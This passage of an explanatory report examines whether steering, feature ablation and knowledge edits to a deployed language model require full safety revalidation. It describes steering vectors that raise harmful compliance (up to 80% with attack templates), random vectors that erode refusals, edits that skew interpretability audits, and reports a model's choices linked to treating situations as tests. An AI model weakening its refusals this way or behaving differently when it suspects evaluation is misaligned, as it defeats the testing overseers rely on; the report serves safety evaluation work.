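# Re-evaluating a deployed AI model after an internal edit: when steering, weight edits and feature ablation call for full revalidation

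## What is an internal edit, and what does full revalidation involve?

A large language model generates text one word or word fragment at a time, using a long series of calculations. The constants in those calculations are the model's weights, which are set by training. Before releasing a leading model, a developer tests it for dangerous abilities, for resistance to misuse and for unwanted behaviour of its own. An internal edit is a change made to the model after release to alter a chosen behaviour without training it again. The developer can add numbers to the intermediate values in the calculations, rewrite a few weights, or cancel one internal signal. The earlier test results then describe a slightly different model from the one in use.

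Suppose a deployed model is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with whatever opinion the user has just stated, and the developer wants to reduce this. One fix is to add a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's calculations. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two open models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. Before steering, they sided with the user on philosophical questions 59.7% and 84% of the time, respectively. On Gemma, a vector taken from the model playing a sceptic lowered the rate by 9.6 percentage points. Under the same kind of steering, Qwen correctly judged all 16 factual claims it was given, half of which were false. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the models' general abilities survived.

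A workshop paper can reasonably stop there, but a developer with real users also has to decide whether to re-run the coding tests, the tests of how the model handles dangerous requests, or every test.

### What an edit touches

A language model is a stack of layers. Gemma 2 27B has 46 and Qwen 3 32B has 64. For each token (a word or word fragment), the model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back. These computed numbers are called activations, and they change with every token, while the weights stay fixed. Most of the weights are in matrices. A typical step multiplies an input list z by a matrix W and, in some models, adds a constant list c, called the bias, to give Wz + c.

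Researchers often treat a concept such as flattery or French as a direction in the space of activations, and call that direction a feature. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of steering on the weaker assumption that this structure is only approximately linear but stable enough for interventions to work. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives a reason for care even with this assumption. He trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths, and found pairs of vectors that each work for their own task but steer for an unrelated one when added together. Changing an edit's strength can therefore change what it does, and testing two edits separately doesn't show how they behave together.

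### The three edits

Steering adds a multiple of a vector v to the activations h at some layer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering, its sign sets the direction, and setting it to zero turns the steering off. To make a vector against sycophancy, Kelkar and colleagues' standard method uses about 2,000 two-choice questions and takes the difference between the average activations on the sycophantic answers and those on the honest answers. They then tried several values of α on a separate set of questions. Steering too strongly breaks the model; at α = 500, one of their vectors made Qwen do nothing but repeat a single phrase. Random vectors of the same size as the working ones also lowered Qwen's sycophancy score on average, so part of the effect there may come from disturbing the model in any way. The developer stores only the vector, the layer, α and a few lines of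 code (a "hook") that add the vector while the model runs.

Feature ablation removes a direction. If r is a vector of length one, then

h′ = h − r rᵀh

Here rᵀh is a number, the amount of r present in h, and the formula subtracts that much of r from h. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this operation vector rejection. The direction can come from the same subtraction of averages or from a dictionary of features learned by a second network. The edit is again stored as a vector and a hook, and deleting the hook restores the model. Unlike steering, ablation changes different inputs by different amounts, and it leaves activations with no component along r unchanged.

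A rank-one weight change adds to a matrix the product of a column a and a row bᵀ:

W′ = W + abᵀ

The layer's output then shifts by a(bᵀz), where the list b determines which inputs trigger the change and a determines the direction in which the output shifts. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a well-known method for knowledge edits, takes this form. Knowledge edits are small computed changes to the weights meant to replace one fact or a batch of facts. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) classes ROME as "locate-then-edit" because it first traces which neurons matter for a fact, then computes new values for their weights. The paper scores an edited model on whether it gives the new answer, gives it when someone rephrases the question, draws the right consequences from it, and answers unrelated questions exactly as before. The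 last score, called locality, is the field's usual check for off-target effects, which are unintended changes in behaviour. A knowledge edit is normally saved in a new weights file. To undo it, the developer subtracts abᵀ or reloads the old file.

A model with two-number activations can illustrate all three edits. Suppose W doubles the first number of its input and leaves the second unchanged, with no bias. Both v and r are (0.6, 0.8), steering uses α = −1, and the rank-one change uses a = (0, 3) and b = (1, −1).

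| Input z | Unedited output | Steered | r removed | Rank-one change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) | (0.8, −0.6) | (2, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.2) | (−0.48, 0.36) | (0, −2) |

Steering moves both outputs by the same (−0.6, −0.8). The second output's component along r was only 0.8, so steering takes it past zero to −0.2. Ablation removes exactly the component along r, which is 2 in the top row and 0.8 in the bottom row, leaving zero in both. The rank-one change leaves the top row unchanged, because bᵀz happens to be zero there, but moves the bottom row a long way. If the second number represented some unrelated habit, such as explaining an answer, its drop from 1 to 0.2 under steering would be an off-target effect.

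### Changed weights and unchanged weights

Ostermann and colleagues describe steering as local and reversible change "without parameter updates", which sets it apart from fine-tuning (further training on new examples). That is an accurate account of how engineers run steering, but the model computes the same result as it would with a different bias. Adding αv to a layer's output at every token turns Wz + c into Wz + c + αv, which equals Wz + (c + αv). In the example, giving the layer a bias of (−0.6, −0.8) reproduces the "Steered" column to the digit. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put steering and fine-tuning into one formula, in which fine-tuning may change both W and c and steering changes c alone. For a square matrix 4,096 numbers wide, a steering vector holds 4,096 numbers, while a full rewrite of the matrix holds about 16.8 million.

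Zhu and Khalili (2026) give the general rule in *WAQS*. A run-time change folds exactly into a neighbouring layer if it is affine, meaning it multiplies the activations by a fixed matrix M and adds a fixed vector s. If the original layer has weights W and bias c, the new one has weights MW and bias Mc + s, and the result is an ordinary model file that needs no hook. Constant steering uses M = I (the identity matrix) and s = αv, while ablation uses M = I − r rᵀ and s = 0.

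Ablation needs one more step because every earlier layer contributes to the residual stream, and projecting r out of one matrix only stops that matrix from writing along r. If a developer projects r out of every matrix that writes to the stream, along with any biases and the table of starting values for each token, nothing along r enters the stream. The activations then match those of a model with a hook that removes r after every step. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) gives the new matrix as the old one minus its part along the direction, or W′ = W − r rᵀW in the notation above. This is a rank-one change, with a = −r and bᵀ = rᵀW. In the example, W becomes a matrix with rows (1.28, −0.48) and (−0.96, 0.36), which yields the "r removed" column directly.

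According to the same paper, a constant offset cannot go into the weights. This is true of a weight matrix without a bias term, and many current models have no bias terms. But even in those models, a weight edit can act like a steering vector. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, retrained as few as 140 weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model without bias terms that tends to get stuck repeating itself. The changes were mostly in weights whose inputs hardly vary from token to token, so each change added a nearly constant amount to the output. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of such an edit.

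Researchers have already disagreed about what to call one edit. On 2 November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had rewritten 0.016% of the weights of the same small Qwen model and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The paper presented this as a model natively editing weights. A week later, *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) expressed the edit as a rank-one change in each of two layers, built from two vectors, a and b. Vector a is the direction in which activations drift when the model loops, and b lists how strongly to push against that drift. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) then argued that the edit was activation steering, with a strength that depends on the current activations. Both descriptions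 are correct. Barry's figures also show that the model's score on an instruction-following test rose from 21.0 to 62.3, although the request had been for better mathematics. That gain was welcome, but a rule based on the number of changed weights would have classed the edit as trivial.

The equivalence does not always hold. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) steers only at the last token of the prompt, whereas a bias acts at every token. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the steering vector by the length of the current activations, which is not an affine operation, so no fixed weights reproduce it exactly. Some models rescale a layer's output before adding it to the stream, so the constant must be added after the rescaling, where the original design may have no parameter to hold it. Because of rounding, a model with the vector folded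 into its weights can also differ in the last digits from one that adds the vector through a hook. For the reverse conversion, *First-Order Steering* (2026) approximates an arbitrary weight change with a steering vector and gives a bound on the error.

The form of an edit also doesn't show how it was made. In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) trained about 100,000 bias parameters by reinforcement learning and call the results steering vectors. These vectors have the same form as one made by subtracting two averages, but they fall outside the definition of an internal edit because making them took a training run.

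### What a new model goes through

Full revalidation means repeating, on the edited model, all the evaluations, reviews and approvals that a new model would receive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an idea of how much work this involves. It begins with tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic judged that the model could help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not stand in for the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Further tests measure how far the model could automate AI research and how well it finds and exploits software flaws.

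The next tests, for misuse and refusal, cover users' wellbeing, bias and requests that touch the company's usage policy. Fable also runs behind classifiers, separate programs that block risky exchanges, and testers need to check what these miss and what they block by mistake. In red-teaming, testers try to get round the safeguards by any means they can think of. Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity in Fable 5.1. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the card for the next version also covers the model's safety when it acts as an agent, including its resistance to instructions hidden in the material it reads.

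An alignment assessment tests whether the model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. For Mythos 5.2 this included automated audits, which the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked a concrete choice by the model to its treating the situation as a test. Outsiders also run tests, as the research organisation METR did when it checked how far Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research. The last step is sign-off. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an overall assessment of risk and a review process that precedes even internal use.

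A targeted re-test repeats only the evaluations that the developer thinks the edit could affect, and compares the results with those of the baseline, the last version to be fully validated. For the flattery edit, it might cover sycophancy, factual accuracy and refusals, since a more contrary model may also turn down more requests. It would leave out the weapons and hacking tests, METR's assessment, the open-ended audits and the formal approval. This saves a lot of work, but it mainly gives up the open-ended searching, in which red-teamers and auditors can find behaviour that nobody thought to test for. A targeted re-test covers only what is on the developer's list, and that list is hard to write. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) found significant side effects in 33–50% of the pairs of behaviours it tested.

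An edit can also change the readings of tools used to audit the model. For the top row of the table, a tool that measures the amount of r in the activations would read 2 before any edit and 1 after steering. After ablation, it would read 0 for every input. If an audit relies on such a tool, the developer has to recalibrate it before trusting the audit of the edited model.

### A new model, or more tests?

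Deciding whether an edited model counts as a new model does not settle how much to re-test, as ordinary releases show. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but their safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity differ, so a result on how well Fable's safeguards hold cannot be assumed to apply to Mythos. Conversely, version 5.2 was a new release, but the part of its system card on alignment risk is, in Mowshowitz's heading, an update "as a Delta", meaning that it describes what had changed since an earlier assessment.

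Internal edits widen the gap. Under a rule that treats any change to the weights file as a new model requiring full revalidation, a developer who folds the anti-flattery vector into a bias would have to run every test on the list, while one who adds the same vector through a hook would have to run none. Users of the two systems would get the same answers, apart from rounding differences. How much to re-test should depend on which behaviours may have changed, not on where the developer stores the vector.

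Identity still matters for other purposes, such as establishing which version an incident report refers to, which documents describe it and who is responsible for it. A model steered through a hook has the same weights file as the baseline, so checking the file alone would not reveal the change. A usable record has to list the steering vector, its strength, and the layer and tokens at which it applies.

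## What else changes when a fact is edited into the weights?

Editing one fact into a model usually changes other answers, and can make the model wrong about other facts on the same subject. After enough edits, the model also gets worse at mathematics, at answering questions about a text and at judging which requests to refuse. How many edits this takes depends heavily on the method. With ROME, a hundred edits can destroy a model's mathematical ability, while a model edited with the later method AlphaEdit holds up for about 3,000 edits.

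### How ROME rewrites one fact

ROME grew out of an attempt to find where a model stores facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which usually made the model get the answer wrong. In the third, they kept the noise but restored the activations at one layer and one token to their normal values, then measured how much of the answer's probability came back. Over 1,000 facts, restoring activations helped most in two places. One was just before the answer, as expected, and the other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. In those middle layers, most of the effect came from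 the feed-forward part, which consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear step between them.

ROME edits the second of these matrices, W, and treats it as a lookup table. The input to W is a key, which identifies the subject, and the output is a value, which carries what the model has stored about that subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, a developer first runs the model on a set of short random texts that end with "Space Needle", reads the input to W at the last token of the name, and averages these inputs to get the key k. A gradient search then finds a target value t, an output that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces Wk. The search also penalises any change in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the landmark stays a landmark. Finally, the developer computes the rank-one change that makes W return t for the key k:

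W′ = W + (t − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C reduces the edit's effect on other keys. It is the sum of each key's outer product with itself (kkᵀ) over a sample of Wikipedia text, so it is large in the directions that ordinary inputs use most. Multiplying by its inverse turns the edit away from those directions.

In the two-number layer from the previous section, W doubles the first number and leaves the second unchanged. Suppose the developer wants the key (0, 1) to return (0, −2), and the sample contains a hundred keys equal to (1, 1), one equal to (1, 0) and one equal to (0, 1).

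| Input | Unedited output | Edit without C | Edit with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), the edited key | (0, 1) | (0, −2) | (0, −2) |
| (1, 1), common | (2, 1) | (2, −2) | (2, 0.97) |
| (1, 0), rare | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 2.97) |

With C, the output for the common input barely changes. But the output for the rare input, which the plain edit left alone, now changes by almost as much as the output for the edited key. Using C protects inputs that appear often in the sample, and in this example it shifts the damage to one that rarely appears there.

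### From one fact to thousands

ROME handles one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, computes one update for a whole batch. If the columns of K are the new keys and the columns of R are the gaps between the target values and the current outputs, the update is

Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

ROME requires the layer to return the target exactly. MEMIT only minimises the total squared error, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, so it can leave a small error on a new fact to avoid a larger one on old facts. A constant sets how heavily errors on old facts count. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. After MEMIT inserted 10,000 false facts in a single batch, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 98.9%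 of cases.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) protects existing facts more strictly. It collects the keys for 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and allows only updates Δ for which ΔK₀ = 0. Then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, so the layer returns the same values as before for every sampled fact. Such updates lie in the null space of K₀, the directions in which no sampled key has a component. Real keys have a small component in nearly every direction, so the method treats a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is below 0.01. A further term penalises changes to facts added by earlier edits.

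This guarantee holds only for the sample, and only up to that cut-off. In the two-number layer, suppose the sample held only the key (1, 1). Whatever method is used, an edit that leaves the output for (1, 1) exactly unchanged and moves (0, 1) to its target must also send (1, 0) to (2, 3), because (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1).

### What the usual scores miss

Researchers usually report three of the scores described in the previous section: efficacy (the new answer to the original prompt), generalisation (the new answer to rephrased prompts) and locality, also called specificity (answers to questions outside the edit). A model can get a good locality score despite a lot of damage, depending on the test's questions and how the answers are marked.

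The zsRE dataset tests each edit with one randomly chosen, unrelated question. In Meng and colleagues' ROME experiments, GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of these correctly before any edit and between 23.2% and 24.9% after edits by seven different methods, so the edits appeared to do little damage. The same researchers then built CounterFact, which includes questions about similar subjects. After an edit that makes Pierre Curie's field medicine, for example, the test might include a question about another physicist. On CounterFact, ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact, which had scored 23.2% on zsRE, reduced the share of correct answers about similar subjects from 78.1% to 40.4%. ROME reduced it only to 75.4%. Meng and colleagues concluded that the zsRE score is not a sensitive measure of damage.

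CounterFact also misses some failures. It normally compares the probabilities of two given answers, so a model that chooses at random scores about 50%, and the model doesn't have to write anything. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on 10,000 new facts, the model preferred the new answer 99.4% of the time but could no longer generate usable text. CounterFact's answers are also short. Park and Jo (2026) report in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* that about 98% of them are a single token for a Llama model. In diffusion models, which fill in masked words over several passes, they found that edits with one-token answers worked, but edits failed more often as the answers got longer.

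A locality score also means little without the score before the edit. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a method called MEND kept 83.0% of neighbours correct, against 83.5% for the unedited model, because it had hardly changed the model. A score that is low after an edit may also have been low before it. In the benchmark by He and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B got 14.3% on the zsRE locality questions before editing and 8.4% after AlphaEdit had made the edits in the dataset, a loss of about two-fifths. Locality questions in any dataset test only facts, not whether the model can still solve an equation or turn down a dangerous request.

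### Facts about the same subject

An edit should change some other facts and leave the rest alone. If a country has a new president, its first lady has probably changed too, but the president's place of birth has not. RippleEdits, a benchmark from 2024, tests both. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes its six measures. Four check whether the consequences of an edit follow, including when a question uses another name for the subject or needs several steps. The other two check whether facts that should stay the same do.

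Dong and colleagues applied MEMIT to Llama 3 8B one edit at a time, undoing each before the next. The edit succeeded in 99.8% of cases, but the model gave the logically implied answer in only 18.6%. Part of this gap arises because some benchmark questions depend on a linking fact, such as which city a university is in, that the model had wrong before the edit. Dong and colleagues' own remedy uses logical rules to derive the consequences of an edit and edits those in as well. It raised the share of logically implied answers the model got right to 58.7%, but the success rate of the original edits fell to 90.0%.

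An edit can also corrupt facts that should have stayed the same. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J with the RippleEdits benchmark. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. AlphaEdit corrupted more of these facts than ROME did, at 71.2% against 65.9%.

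This is compatible with ROME's mild losses on CounterFact, because CounterFact tests facts about other subjects. In ROME and its successors, the key represents the subject, and the edit replaces the value stored under that key. Other facts about the same subject use the same key, so the edit can directly affect them. AlphaEdit's sample of Wikipedia facts would protect them only if it happened to cover that subject, and then it would also interfere with the edit. Huang and colleagues found more damage where the facts to be preserved had keys close together, though they present this as a correlation. Even a single edit therefore calls for testing everything else the model should know about that subject.

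### Reasoning and question answering

Damage to general abilities usually takes more edits. He et al. review earlier studies in which editing made models more accurate on the chosen facts but worse at reasoning and question answering. However, one of those studies found that a single ROME edit could make a model collapse.

He and colleagues compared 12 methods in their own benchmark, mostly on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, under conditions closer to real use. Much earlier work had used "teacher forcing", which means feeding the model the correct answer token by token and checking only whether it predicts each next token. He and colleagues instead let the models write their answers freely and had another model grade them. When they applied all the zsRE edits to Llama 3.1 8B one after another, the model gave the new facts correctly 69.5% of the time with AlphaEdit and never with ROME.

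They also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers, on five sets of mathematics problems. Its average score was 53.5% before editing, 50.7% after 10 ROME edits and zero after 100. With AlphaEdit, it scored 53.1% after 100 edits. A developer who checked the ROME model after 10 edits would have seen a drop of under three points and might reasonably have continued editing.

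Reasoning also undid some edits. In one case, the researchers had edited the model to name "Dagobert" as the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model began with that name, wrote "Wait, no", and settled on Clovis I, which was neither the old answer nor the new one. A test that checked only the first word would have counted this edit as a success.

For comparison, the researchers stored the new facts as text outside the model and added the relevant ones to the prompt. On the same Llama test, this method gave the right answer 84.4% of the time, and the locality score did not fall. It makes each reply slower but does not change the weights.

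### How damage grows over successive edits

Developers who correct facts as they go will make edits in sequence. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested this on GPT-J, editing one fact at a time. Locality fell continuously, and the model gradually lost earlier edits before catastrophic forgetting set in. Over 2,000 edits, ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT did. The MEMIT paper found that ROME worked well on GPT-J for 10 edits but was already deteriorating at 32.

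The number of rounds of editing seems to matter as well as the number of facts. Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one MEMIT batch, and 73.7% of neighbouring facts stayed correct. Fang and colleagues used the same method to insert 2,000 facts into the same model in 20 successive batches, and only 63.6% stayed correct. The unedited model scored about 83% in both papers. A developer who has kept the baseline model and a list of past edits may therefore do better to apply all the edits to the baseline in one batch than to keep updating the edited model, although neither paper set out to test this.

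AlphaEdit delays the decline considerably. Fang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on six language tasks and found its performance intact after 3,000 edits, whereas with older methods all six scores were approaching zero after 2,000. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main results at 2,000 edits and then extended the test to 10,000. The table gives their efficacy results on CounterFact, in per cent.

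| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |

This score compares two answers, so the figures at 5,000 edits are at chance level. Locality was also close to 50%. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may have used up the null space. They could not tell whether GPT-J's recovery at 10,000 edits was real or a fault in the evaluation, and a rebound that large is a reason to be cautious about the whole last column.

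Scores on the wider tests fell less abruptly, but these tests matter more for safety. On MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, Llama 3 8B fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, it fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, with a sharp drop after about 5,000 edits. Its score also dropped sharply at around that point on XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that sound alarming. None of the edits concerned refusals. A lower XSTest score could mean that the model refuses too little or too much, and either would undermine a safety evaluation done before the edits. GPT-J's scores fell less on these tests, but they were lower to start with.

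Suresh and Hariharan also found that edited models wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, even though their efficacy, generalisation and locality scores all matched those in the original paper. A bug in the published code caused part of the incoherence. Fixing it repaired the unedited model's output but not the edited model's, and they could not determine whether another bug or the editing itself caused the remaining problem.

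On some newer models, AlphaEdit failed after far fewer edits. After 2,000 edits to Gemma 2 2B, the share of unrelated zsRE questions it answered correctly fell from 12.4% to 0.5%, and most of the edits had not worked either. Gemma 2 rescales the output of its feed-forward layers before adding it to the residual stream. AlphaEdit's calculation ignores this step, which is probably why its guarantee did not carry over to this model design.

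Because the harm accumulates, a model can get worse overall even if each edited version passes a comparison with the one just before it. Testers have to compare each edited model with the baseline version and record how many edits separate the two.

### Why a small edit can do disproportionate damage

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on dimensional collapse, a pattern in which a model's activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. In layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest direction carries about 40 million times as much signal as the weakest. The paper shares authors with the 2025 benchmark and reuses many of its results, so the two are not independent evidence of damage.

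For each direction, the paper divides the change that an edit causes by the typical size of the activations there before the edit:

R = |c| / s

Here c is the change along the direction and s is the root mean square of the original activations along it. Suppose an edit shifts the activations by 1 along each of two directions. If s is 100 along the first, R is 0.01 and the shift is negligible, but if s is 0.01 along the second, R is 100 and the shift is far larger than the original activations. Ren and colleagues found that a single edit often pushed R above 1 in many directions. If successive edits all push the same way, R grows in proportion to their number. In practice the weak directions also shift as edits accumulate, which Ren and colleagues expect to make the problem worse.

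To connect this with behaviour, they compared R with the usual scores over a sequence of edits. Higher R went with lower locality for ROME (rank correlation −0.91) and MEMIT (−0.73), but there was almost no relationship for AlphaEdit (0.03). The account therefore fits the two older methods but doesn't yet explain how the newer one fails.

Even for the older methods, the evidence is suggestive at best. Both R and the damage tend to increase with the number of edits, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. A large R also doesn't show that the direction matters, since a model may not use its weakest signals. If the researchers used single-precision arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, some of the smallest values may be rounding error. They call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis. If it holds up, the size of a weight change would be a poor guide to its effects,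 because a small change in a weak direction could matter more than a large one in a strong direction.

### What small models can say about frontier models

Almost all of these results come from open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest model tested is GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, its share of correct neighbours fell by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 9.8 for GPT-J, which is less than a third of its size. Ren and colleagues report similar trends in models with 13 and 14 billion parameters. Within this range, bigger models are not noticeably safer to edit.

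Some of these findings should carry over to frontier models. If a developer changes a weight matrix that many inputs share, the output changes for every input with a component along the edited direction, whatever the model's size. A sample of protected facts will also always be incomplete. The number of edits a model can take before it breaks down may not carry over, because it differs between models of similar size and depends on design details that frontier developers seldom publish. Wider layers may offer more unused directions and so allow more edits, but none of these experiments tests that.

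CounterFact's edits are also unusual because they insert falsehoods, which clash with what the model has learned about the subject. A developer would normally insert something true, which may do less harm. But a frontier developer could not assume that 3,000 edits, or even 100, are safe without measuring how its own model degrades as edits accumulate.

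## What else changes when activations are steered or a feature is removed?

Steering a model towards a harmless trait often changes how readily it refuses dangerous requests, even when its scores on general knowledge tests barely change. Removing a direction from the activations can do the same. The size of the change depends on the vector, the model and the steering strength, and in at least one careful test a steering vector did no measurable harm.

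### How a vector picks up more than one trait

Many steering vectors, like the vector against sycophancy described earlier, are differences between average activations on two kinds of answer. In one common method, Contrastive Activation Addition, the developer runs the model on each multiple-choice question twice, once with the answer that shows the trait and once with the opposite answer, and compares one layer's activations at the answer letter. Anything that depends only on the question cancels out because both runs share it, but any other consistent difference between the two kinds of answer stays in the vector along with the trait. Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, one for flattery and one for inclination to refuse. If flattering answers average (3, 1) and honest answers average (1, 2), the vector is (2, −1). Adding it to a harmful request with activations (1, 2)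 gives (3, 1), which makes the model more flattering and halves its inclination to refuse. A developer who wants less flattery would subtract the vector, giving (−1, 3), and the model might start refusing harmless requests.

Using more questions doesn't solve this. Averaging removes accidental differences, but a difference that recurs in every question survives however many there are.

### The safety audit

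In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) measured how steering affected six open models' responses to harmful requests. The models were Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers built vectors for nine traits with no explicit link to refusing, including sycophancy, openness and survival instinct. They then gave the steered models the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test of resistance to misuse, both as written and inside two simple attack templates. Another model judged the replies.

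Steering Qwen 14B with a "self-awareness" vector raised its compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple attack raised it to 80%. Across all the vectors and models tested, steering raised harmful compliance by as much as 57 percentage points and lowered it by as much as 50.

The jump from 4% to 42% is unusually large. Without an attack, steering usually moved the rate by less than 15 points, and the average shift on Qwen 14B across all traits and strengths was 3.3 points. With the two attack templates, the averages on that model were 20.6 and 15.6 points. A developer who re-tested only plain harmful requests would have missed most of the damage.

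A trait's name was a poor predictor of what its vector did. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made the models more willing to help with harmful requests, as expected. Steering towards coordination with other AI systems or towards hostility to LGBTQ rights made them less willing. The hostility vector also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, so a lower rate of harmful compliance isn't necessarily an improvement.

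The self-awareness vector barely affected Qwen 14B's general ability, lowering its MMLU score by one point (from 78.2 to 77.2) at the highest strength tested. Other models changed more. Llama 2 7B lost up to 8.5 points on MMLU and Qwen 7B gained up to 12.3, so Li and colleagues are wrong to describe ability as virtually unchanged on every model. On all four Qwen models, scores on TriviaQA, a factual quiz, were identical to a tenth of a point under every vector listed, which is odd if the vector was really acting during the quiz.

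Larger Qwen models tended to shift more under attack. With one template, the average shift grew steadily from 3.3 points at 3 billion parameters to 17.9 at 32 billion, but with the other it peaked at 14 billion. These results give no reason to expect frontier models to be less sensitive, though they don't show that the trend continues.

### Overlap with the direction for refusal

Earlier research found that one direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether the model refuses. Researchers compute this direction by subtracting the average activations on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Li and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each steering vector and this refusal direction. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the two-number example, where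 the second number stands for refusal, the vector (2, −1) has a similarity of about −0.45 to the refusal direction.

Steering vectors raised harmful compliance when they pointed away from the refusal direction and lowered it when they pointed towards it. Under one attack template, a vector's overlap with the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in harmful compliance between vectors in every model above 3 billion parameters. Without an attack, overlap sometimes accounted for less of the variation (61% on Qwen 14B). Each figure is based on only nine vectors.

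To test whether the overlap causes the harm, the researchers ablated the refusal direction from each steering vector before adding it, rather than from the activations, which left the model's own refusal signal intact. In the example, (2, −1) becomes (2, 0). If the overlap were the whole cause, the cleaned vectors would have had no effect on refusals. But in the models above 3 billion parameters, the effect shrank by only 15–25% on average. On Qwen 14B, the average shift under one template fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

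Overlap is therefore a useful warning sign, but it explains only a small part of how the damage happens. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, not only the one they removed, and that later layers can undo the cleaning. For example, a later layer that lowers refusal whenever flattery is high would still do so after the developer added (2, 0).

Experiments with random vectors also suggest that overlap is not the full explanation. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) tested models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families that initially refused every harmful request in the test. Adding a random vector raised harmful compliance from zero to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to any fixed direction, including the refusal direction.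 Perhaps adding almost any vector disturbs refusals slightly if it is strong enough, and overlap determines which vectors have a large effect.

Steering vectors that a developer could plausibly want can also weaken refusals. *Steering Externalities* (2026) studies vectors learned from harmless data to make a model comply more with ordinary requests or answer in JSON, a standard data format. These vectors made Llama and Gemma models less likely to open a reply with a refusal, and attacks that adapt to the model's replies succeeded up to 99% of the time. The paper recommends red-teaming any steered model before deployment.

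### Emergent misalignment from a steering vector

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou et al., 2026) tests whether a steering vector can have the same effect.

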